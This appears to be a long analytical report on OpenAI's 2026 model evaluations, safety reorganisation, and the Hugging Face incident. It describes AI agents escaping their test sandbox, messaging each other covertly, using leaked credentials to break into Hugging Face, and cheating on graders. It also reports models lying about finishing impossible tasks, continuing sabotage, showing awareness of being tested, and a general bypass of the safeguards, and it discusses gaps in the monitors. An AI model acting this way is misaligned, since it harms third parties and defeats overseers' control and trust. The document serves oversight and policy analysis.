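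AISI was also running out of hard short tasks. Only six in its collection would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a tight limit on computing, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were both well ahead of that trend.

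In Irregular's tests, the average success rate changed more than the number of challenges solved. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of its attempts on CyScenarioBench, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4, and each success cost 2.7 times less. Irregular concluded that the model would significantly help novices and moderately skilled hackers, though it still had trouble with practical matters such as operational security, which includes avoiding detection.

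The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was less impressed. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's benchmarks, but CAISI's specialists saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model directly. OpenAI's summary gives no scores for these tests. The specialists may have been looking for new ideas, while a model can do well on most of the other tests by persisting with known techniques. OpenAI attributed the higher cyber range score to persistence.

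### Why OpenAI didn't rate it Critical

A model that can attack many well-protected real systems without human help counts as Critical. OpenAI looked for this ability with an internal test called VulnLMP. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 the source code of widely used software, including browsers, and enough computing power to follow many leads at once for several days. A crash counted only as a lead, and the model had to produce evidence that a separate checking system could confirm.

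GPT-5.5 found credible flaws and in some cases gained limited control over the program, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was the model's poor judgement about which leads deserved more work. The company treated the result as evidence for a High rating and against a Critical one. The card gives no comparable score for GPT-5.4.

That test is sensible, but a negative result depends on how thoroughly the testers look. OpenAI acknowledges that longer runs or better tools could reveal more.

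Irregular later gave GPT-5.5 a harder benchmark, in which models look for unknown flaws in current commercial software and hardware. The model solved 11 of 205 challenges and none of the 12 in the hardest group. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found serious flaws in widely used products, and OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them. GPT-5.5 could sometimes discover dangerous flaws in real products, but far too rarely to meet the Critical definition, so the High rating looks right.

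### Biology and AI research

OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 as High in biology and did the same with GPT-5.5, so the new model needed the same category of safeguards whatever its scores. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5* that the score on a test of finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures rose from 36% to 50%. OpenAI's benchmark for a strong human expert was 36.4%. But GPT-5.5 was almost useless at predicting which of five similar proteins would bind to a target, and did worse than GPT-5.4.

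Some of the warning levels were lenient. OpenAI had decided in advance that a 30-point rise in the general biochemistry score would call for further investigation. GPT-5.4 had scored 31.0%, so GPT-5.5 would have needed about 61% to reach that level, and it scored 32.3%. For the protein test, OpenAI set the level of concern at 50% in April and lowered it to 30% by July, after surveying 20 experts. GPT-5.5 scored far below both, but the change shows how much these levels depend on judgement.

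SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested two pre-release versions, published its own account. OpenAI had turned off its biology filters for the assessment. The later version scored 52.0% on 322 practical virology questions, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before and any of the human experts who had taken the test. No earlier OpenAI model had beaten all the experts.

GPT-5.5 didn't lead on every test. On questions about very rare expert knowledge, it scored 53.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, compared with 4.9% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested GPT-5.4 with its filters on in at least some of the comparisons, so the difference in refusals doesn't prove that OpenAI made the new model more permissive.

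Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions. The models usually discussed dangerous topics in general terms and withheld practical details. The scientists thought this would limit how much the models could help novices, but that an experienced researcher could still benefit from good high-level advice.

SecureBio's account is less reassuring than OpenAI's summary of it. Both mention the consistent refusals, and both warn that nobody had systematically tested how well they would withstand a determined user. But SecureBio also reported that testers could weaken some refusals, and that the model sometimes refused a request and then gave part of the answer anyway. OpenAI left both findings out of the card. A count of refusals overstates the model's safety if some of them contain useful help.

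CAISI examined whether GPT-5.5 could assist biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in helpfulness over a version of the original GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. This fits SecureBio's results, since a model can get better at exam questions without becoming much more useful to someone who is already an expert.

OpenAI found no plausible chance that GPT-5.5 had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. It asked the model to debug 41 real problems from its own experiments, and GPT-5.5 got a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4. However, according to thezvi, GPT-5.5 reached medal standard in 37% of data science competitions, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4.

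GPT-5.5 solved almost none of the problems in a test based on 20 research bottlenecks, but OpenAI discovered by July that some of them were impossible under the test conditions. The debugging result is stronger evidence because the model could do that task but hadn't improved much at it.

### Mistakes in ordinary use

Most users will never ask for help with a cyberattack, but they may let the model edit their files or read their email. The table gives the results of four of OpenAI's tests of more everyday risks, as reported in the first published version of the card. Higher scores are better.

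| What OpenAI tested | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding accidental destruction of a user's data | 90% | 86% |
| Undoing all of its own changes, and only those | 52% | 18% |
| Resisting hostile instructions hidden in connected services | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Following the rules in long simulated conversations about self-harm | 93.7% | 97.7% |

The model became more careful with files but easier to trick through prompt injection (third row), in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. Its failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. GPT-5.5 has a perfect score on the same kind of test in OpenAI's July card. OpenAI may have fixed the problem after the release, since it uses recent versions of older models for its comparisons.

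OpenAI chose difficult cases for most of these tests, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. It also tested GPT-5.5 for deception on a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Some kinds of deception became more common and others less common. The model appeared to invent facts more often, but OpenAI suspected that its method of removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms, and promised to investigate. Mowshowitz objected that a company without time to check a bad result should assume it is real.

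### Replaying OpenAI's own coding sessions

OpenAI's best evidence about behaviour came from real work. Its staff had been using GPT-5.4 and an early version of GPT-5.5 to write code, which left a large record of sessions. For the test, OpenAI took the beginning of a session and had each model continue from the same point:

1. The model saw everything that had happened so far, and chose what to do next.
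2. When it ran a command or used an outside service, a simulator supplied the response. Nothing it did could damage a real system.
3. An automated monitor looked for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that went against what the user wanted, and graded it from 0 to 4.

The simulation was realistic. When OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, the model was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

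GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misalignment was low in severity. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which changes it could make, and started changing things when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases, and the monitor never rated a case 4.

A rate of 0.01% is one case in 10,000, so a million similar cases would produce about 100 serious incidents. The rate is reassuring for a single user but less so for a company running agents all day. OpenAI also warned that the result applies mainly to its own internal use, since customers do different work.

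The monitor's own test results are another reason for caution. It detected 97.6% of known severity 3 behaviour, but only 69% of borderline cases. OpenAI also removed individual categories from the monitor's instructions to test how it would handle unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. It still detected 95% of the severity 3 cases, but graded fewer than half of them as 3. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases graded 3 or 4, so they could easily have missed a serious new problem that the monitor had detected. OpenAI was working on a way to pass unusual low-graded cases to human reviewers.

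Later results suggest that the small increase was part of a trend. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and saw a similar rise when its staff used the model. It suspected that this was partly due to greater persistence, which had also helped GPT-5.5 on the cyber range.

### Lying about an impossible task

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 lied about finishing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

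This is the clearest decline in the system card, and it matters for ordinary users because someone who gives an agent several hours of work may have only the agent's own report that it did the job. But Apollo found no deception in any of its other tests of hidden misconduct. GPT-5.5 was better at sabotage when asked to attempt it, with a mean score of 0.67 against 0.61 for the strongest earlier model. Overall, Apollo saw no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe from a scheming model.

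AISI later found a similar weakness in its hacking tests, where GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 15% of samples. It also placed models partway through AI safety research that someone had already begun to sabotage. GPT-5.5 actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases and GPT-5.4 in about 2%. AISI advised caution in comparing these rates because it didn't have either model's full reasoning.

### When a model suspects that it is being tested

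Apollo also read the reasoning that GPT-5.5 wrote before it acted. In 22.1% of samples, the model showed at least moderate awareness that it might be in an alignment test. The figure was 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3-Codex.

This awareness makes good test results less reliable, because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 22.1% of tasks, testers will see misbehaviour in 7.8% of all tasks. If it suspects one in half the tasks, they will see 5%. Users rarely look like testers, so they will see a rate close to 10%.

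One of Apollo's best results has this problem. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50% on a set of questions, to see whether it would hide its ability. It didn't, and answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of those samples the model showed that it suspected an alignment test, and sometimes it correctly named the kind of test. This awareness disappeared completely when Apollo removed the reason to score badly, so the incentive itself had made the model suspicious.

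A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make bad results harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out in July that a model may be careless because it thinks it is in an artificial setting where nothing matters. That could explain some of the lying about the impossible task, but a user can't rely on a model that tells the truth only when it believes the work is real.

The 22.1% figure is also less exact than it looks. In July, OpenAI reported that Apollo had found awareness in 43% of samples for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't explain why the number for GPT-5.5 had almost doubled, and Apollo may have used different tests or a different version. All these numbers count only suspicions that a model writes down, so a lower rate could mean that a model is less suspicious or that it writes its suspicions down less often.

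OpenAI tested whether its models could control the form of their written reasoning on request, for example by using only lowercase letters, because a model that can do this might also be able to hide its intentions. With reasoning 50,000 characters long, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 succeeded 0.3% of the time. OpenAI took these low rates as a reason to trust its monitoring more. Mowshowitz replied that the model may not have been trying, in which case the test is weak evidence of what it could do if it had a reason to hide something.

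The replayed coding sessions are probably the best answer to the problem of awareness, because they begin with real work and give the model less reason to be suspicious. When OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, it found hardly any reasoning about graders or monitors. But after evaluating Sol, METR pointed out that pre-release testing can't establish whether training makes a model behave better or only makes it better at evading the monitor. To find out, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, and nothing in GPT-5.5's system card suggests that outsiders had this.

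### Did the safeguards hold?

AISI found a general bypass of the hacking safeguards, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model acted on its own. The bypass took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the configuration error kept AISI from checking the final version.

Other testers OpenAI had engaged also looked for ways around the hacking and biology safeguards. According to OpenAI, the final version blocked every serious bypass they had found and confirmed. That is useful evidence that the repairs dealt with known problems but weaker evidence about new ones, which is why AISI's missing check mattered.

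OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on releases, had an internal version of the cybersecurity findings and judged the safeguards sufficient. The card doesn't indicate whether its members knew by then that AISI had been unable to check the final version.

Shakeel Hashim criticised the release the next day in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). He argued that OpenAI had put powerful hacking abilities on public sale while the public had only the company's word that the protections worked. He objected mainly that a company could decide alone to release a model, whatever the outside testers found. He didn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The repaired safeguards might have been strong, and OpenAI could also monitor requests and ban suspicious accounts.

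Six hours of expert work is still an obstacle for many would-be attackers, who must also avoid detection while using the model repeatedly, although Hashim was right that outsiders could verify little. Mowshowitz thought a team as skilled as AISI's would probably need only modestly longer to break the repaired version, but that safeguards are still worth having because they make misuse harder. OpenAI made its safeguards against hacking stricter for GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, with some inconvenience to legitimate users.

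### Care and haste

OpenAI took considerable care over GPT-5.5. It gave two governments and three outside organisations access before the release, and built new tests for hacking and for behaviour in coding sessions. It also published unflattering results that it could have left out, including the rise in lying and the successful bypass.

The main signs of haste are that OpenAI released the model before AISI could check the repaired safeguards and before OpenAI had explained the apparent rise in invented facts. The missing AISI check was the more serious omission. AISI had needed six hours to develop its original attack, so sending it a correctly configured version and waiting for another attempt would probably have delayed the launch by days, not months. OpenAI would still have had to decide what to do if AISI succeeded again.

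Mowshowitz was harsher about the card as a whole. He had just read Anthropic's much longer reports on Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7, and found OpenAI's thin and "more pro forma", with little sign of curiosity. He complained that OpenAI often compared GPT-5.5 Pro with the standard GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which made it hard to tell how much the Pro version had improved. He expected OpenAI's methods to catch a very large jump in ability, but not a narrow dangerous skill or misalignment that stays hidden in everyday use.

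He nevertheless thought GPT-5.5 was unlikely to pose big new risks, partly because of users' reactions to it. The later tests by AISI and Irregular mostly support him. They found somewhat stronger hacking ability than the April card had reported, but nothing that would have changed the model's rating.

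## What happened to safety at OpenAI after the change?

Within four months of Altman's memo, OpenAI's head of safety systems had left and its models had broken into another company's servers during a test. OpenAI then tightened its controls by pausing some of its training twice, using more computing capacity for monitoring and giving outside assessors more access. Altman is not publicly known to have taken back direct oversight of safety or security.

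### The July reorganisation

On 10 July, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Wired reported on a memo in which Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment. Her title became VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had told colleagues that week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement, according to The Next Web.

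Chen told Wired that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate (Gizmodo quotes his explanation at length). He was probably right about the pace if he was comparing 2026 with 2025, although the wait for GPT-5.6 had been unusually long. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026) reported that he also wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

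Involving safety staff early is useful because they can ask for changes even to pretraining while there is still time. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 too late to ask for changes of that kind.

The disadvantage is that the safety team is less independent. Critics argue, The Next Web noted, that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. The team was also further from Altman in the reporting line than before, since Jain reported to Glaese, Glaese to Chen and Chen to Altman.

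Gizmodo considered whether OpenAI was cutting back its safety procedures to release products faster, and found no direct evidence of it.

### Other departures

Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of Mission Alignment, told colleagues in the same week as Heidecke that he was leaving after nine years. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and was running the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July, according to Axios. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, without an announcement from OpenAI. The Financial Times revealed her exit on 10 August (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*).

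Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Bakalar do not explain their departures in any of these reports. The Axios source's remark about underperforming leaders referred to executives across the company, so it is weak evidence about the safety staff.

Safety leaders had been leaving OpenAI for two years before the memo. Besides Jan Leike and Miles Brundage, Gizmodo lists Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left about a year after Brundage. The July exits continued that pattern, but this time OpenAI lost Heidecke and Agarwal in the same month, and both had taken earlier models through its safety process.

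The teams beneath them were also changing. In August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a "messy reorganization". The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied. By then the company was also dealing with its most serious safety incident to date.

### The Hugging Face incident

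In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking problems when they escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the activity. OpenAI had never planned to release it. Copies of Sol also took part. OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals to measure their full hacking ability.

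The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. An "agent" here is one running copy of a model with its own task.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, which were supposed to work separately |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
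| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | After repairs and a restart of the tests, agents regain internet access |
| 10 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the activity, and its investigators connect it to Hugging Face |
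| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Copies of Sol put some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its side before OpenAI got in touch. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

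The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the correct answers, which they had found by cheating, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had solved each problem, which OpenAI's version did not do.

### How OpenAI explained it

OpenAI blamed four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating for a higher score, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI's training had made at least the first worse. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common, and the training rewarded some of them.

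The choice of test also mattered, because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An agent with an impossible task and a very large reasoning budget has plenty of time to try things it shouldn't. Persistence, which had helped GPT-5.5 score well on OpenAI's own hacking tests in April, led to real damage here.

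Some agents recognised that they were attacking a real company and refused to take part. Others raised the same objection but carried on after another agent told them to go ahead. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

OpenAI also hadn't applied the protections it uses for customers. In later experiments, the ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The purpose of the test explains the weakened refusals but not the lack of monitoring. OpenAI could have run a program throughout the test that read the model's reasoning and alerted staff, since this wouldn't have stopped the model from attempting the task.

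OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier. An alert in June didn't halt the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen activity on it in late May. Their repairs wiped the board by accident, and the agents built a new one three days later. OpenAI's security alert on 19 July came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

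People at OpenAI had the information, but it didn't reach those who needed it, so better software alone wouldn't have fixed this. Chen had named coordination as the main problem in his reorganisation, and the agents were entering Hugging Face's systems within a day of Wired's report on the reorganisation. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

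Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened with the missed signals, while OpenAI's blog post mentioned them only well into the text. OpenAI does say in the post that the incident "should never have occurred" and calls it a "warning shot".

Outsiders can check only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page technical report. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which include the breach but not the weeks in which staff missed the warnings. The public must therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what went wrong inside the company. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review and received regular briefings on the new controls.

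### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed the work in stages.

A second problem followed on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

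On 18 August, OpenAI described its full response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold indefinitely while researchers tested their safeguards on smaller runs. Many research jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

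The new security rules require stronger isolation wherever a model's code runs. OpenAI designed the controls so that a model that breaks through one barrier still can't reach the internet or other internal networks. That was the weakness in July, when the agents got online through a shared service in their test environment.

The new monitoring works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
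2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. If the system finds a serious problem, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes.
4. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

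A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the detectors first flag it. That delay would have been short enough in July, when the agents took about a day to get from the exposed credentials to Hugging Face's servers, but it may be too long for a more capable model. OpenAI wants the system to eventually shut down severe cases automatically.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. This was a substantial commitment, since the company had closed Sora to free up a smaller share of its computing capacity.

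In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on its staff's use of frontier models and on major RL runs, and had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for every RL run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and for all use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. That is partly fair, since its Preparedness Framework already required it to stop and work out safeguards if a model reached the Critical level. But many of the new rules address what failed in July, and OpenAI's own announcement begins with the incident. Axios quoted chief scientist Jakub Pachocki as telling reporters that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency".

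OpenAI still lost time in a close race because of the pause. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also pointed out that neither company was stopping. Both preferred the milder word "pacing".

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and began releasing it two days later, starting with a limited group of organisations. It had announced only 27 days earlier that it couldn't rule out that rating, though it had been testing Astra before then.

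Much of the preparation concerned OpenAI's own security. Greg Brockman told Stratechery that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to protecting its systems. They used Astra to search the live systems for weaknesses and then help repair them. He called Astra "our most aligned model yet" and said safety, security and alignment were almost the bottleneck to development.

The interviewer asked why OpenAI hadn't tested its defences this way before the Hugging Face incident. Brockman replied that a few months earlier the models would have found much less. He added that some of the company's best engineers had begun designing a more secure test environment in the first quarter of the year, though he didn't explain why this work hadn't prevented the breach.

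His answer is only partly convincing. Weaker models may well have missed the flaws that the agents used. But nobody needed a better model to act on what the internal team had seen in May, or to run the existing monitors on more tests.

### Another pause, and three dismissals

On 25 September, three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Hours later it had to stop again, pausing training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the cases. Agents found developer keys and used them to gather data from the Department of Education, which turned out to be public. Others collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without instructions to do so.

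Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI didn't confirm this. The department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Altman wrote that the Hugging Face incident was "still the most severe event we've seen", and the known facts support that.

Reuters later attributed the pause to a different incident, in which one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Both accounts may be right, since the government cases were from the summer and wouldn't by themselves explain an urgent halt in late September. The new escape was more worrying in one respect, because it happened after OpenAI had announced stricter isolation.

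OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, four weeks after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company had barred the models from the internet during training and had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. Those models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI had tested its defences much less rigorously before July, and the results suggest that complete isolation is hard to achieve.

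During the pause, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. An internal investigation had concluded that they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers disputed their dismissals and accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

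The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. A company can have legitimate reasons to punish leaks even when the employees were trying to reduce a danger. The researchers' warning of a "chilling" effect on other staff, reported by Dent (2026) in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, deserves attention either way, because employees who fear for their jobs may be slower to raise concerns, and OpenAI had just learned what can happen when a concern isn't passed on far enough within the company.

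### What outsiders could examine

On 22 October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, based on three weeks of tests by two researchers with deep access, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several gaps through which an agent could have avoided the monitoring OpenAI had in place on 21 July. RL runs had no monitoring when the tests began.

In August, OpenAI had given a more favourable account, saying that it monitored "many" of its frontier RL runs before the incident. METR may have been referring only to the system it tested. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI reported that it now monitors every RL run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

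In mid-November OpenAI extended this kind of access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Each will work within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publish its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

OpenAI didn't choose only friendly assessors. METR had just published criticism of OpenAI's monitoring, and Transluce had connected the company with the attempted hack of a government site. The main limitation is that assessors can study only what OpenAI has agreed to. The Hugging Face analysis was long and detailed, but it couldn't cover May and June because OpenAI hadn't asked for that. Assessors who work inside the company for months should more easily notice what their brief leaves out, even if they then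 have to negotiate permission to study it.

A regulator can decide what to examine without OpenAI's agreement. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

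The Commission may have trouble applying its rules to the Hugging Face incident. The research model that did most of the damage was never on sale, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such tests as research. If they are right, European law covers Sol's smaller part in the breach better than the research model's.

### Who runs safety and security now?

Glaese runs safety under Chen, as far as anyone has reported. Jain was interim head of safety systems in July, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has since found a permanent one.

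Brockman took over security in March, and no report describes a later change. He spoke about the work in detail in September, which suggests he was still closely involved. Dane Stuckey, who joined OpenAI as chief information security officer in 2024, was among the executives responsible for responding to security problems in the summer.

Altman has commented publicly on the pauses and the incidents, and OpenAI hasn't published any change to his final say over releases. But neither OpenAI's announcements nor the news coverage of them describes the safety or security teams as reporting to him again.

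## Does it matter whether the chief executive oversees safety directly?

Whether the chief executive oversees safety directly probably matters less than whether safety staff can take a concern to somebody who gains nothing from a launch. Altman stood to gain from launches even when he oversaw safety. The best evidence from other industries comes from banks. In the financial crisis, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. The March handover may have done some harm, but it is hard to show that Altman would have prevented the Hugging Face incident if he had kept the safety teams.

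### The case against the handover

A safety team that reports to the chief executive can put its case to him before anyone else softens it. Critics cited by The Next Web in July thought a team inside research would lose some of this influence. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, criticized the reporting line from the safety teams through Glaese to Chen on similar grounds, and described this structure as more important than the number of safety leaders who had left.

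The best reply is that OpenAI has since withheld a model on safety grounds under the new structure. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it honestly reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI acted on her team's results even though there were two managers between her and Altman.

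The decision came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, when launching a model with poor safety results would have been unusually embarrassing. OpenAI also lost little by it, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November. Still, nobody has reported a comparable decision from the months when the safety teams answered to Altman.

Critics also object to Chen's other duties. When Chen became chief research officer, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Leadership updates March 2025* (2025) that Chen would "tightly integrate research and product development" so that research became products faster. If the safety team wants another week of testing, the delay slows the work Chen is supposed to speed up.

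When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he explained why this kind of pressure is so strong. AI companies in general have an incentive to cut corners, he wrote, because private and public interests differ and companies find it hard to make believable promises about safety or prove how safe they are (quoted in Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). An extra month of testing costs the developer a month of sales, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who can't tell that the developer did it.

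But Altman has to ship products too, so moving the safety teams back to him wouldn't remove the incentive. OpenAI had the same problem under an earlier structure. Meyer reports that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between cautious researchers and the commercial team, and that staff got nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024.

Employees also notice what their chief executive spends time on, and many adjust their own work to match. SiliconSnark joked that a chief executive could show his priorities by attending at least one safety meeting per quarter, and that Altman had chosen data centres.

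Former staff have complained about OpenAI's priorities without blaming how Altman spends his time. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for major launches, resigned in October. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Jasmine Wang, one of three safety employees OpenAI had just dismissed, thought the company was teaching staff to keep quiet. She warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI denies punishing anyone for doing so and told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

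Altman's attention hadn't guaranteed much, however. OpenAI seems to have had no head of preparedness for about nine of the ten months in which he is known to have overseen Safety Systems. After he stepped back, the company committed computing capacity to monitoring, which is a stronger sign of commitment to safety than a chief executive's meetings because it costs more.

### The case for it

In July 2026, Chen argued mainly for involving safety staff earlier. Several AI safety experts outside OpenAI had made a related argument after the company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. They told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

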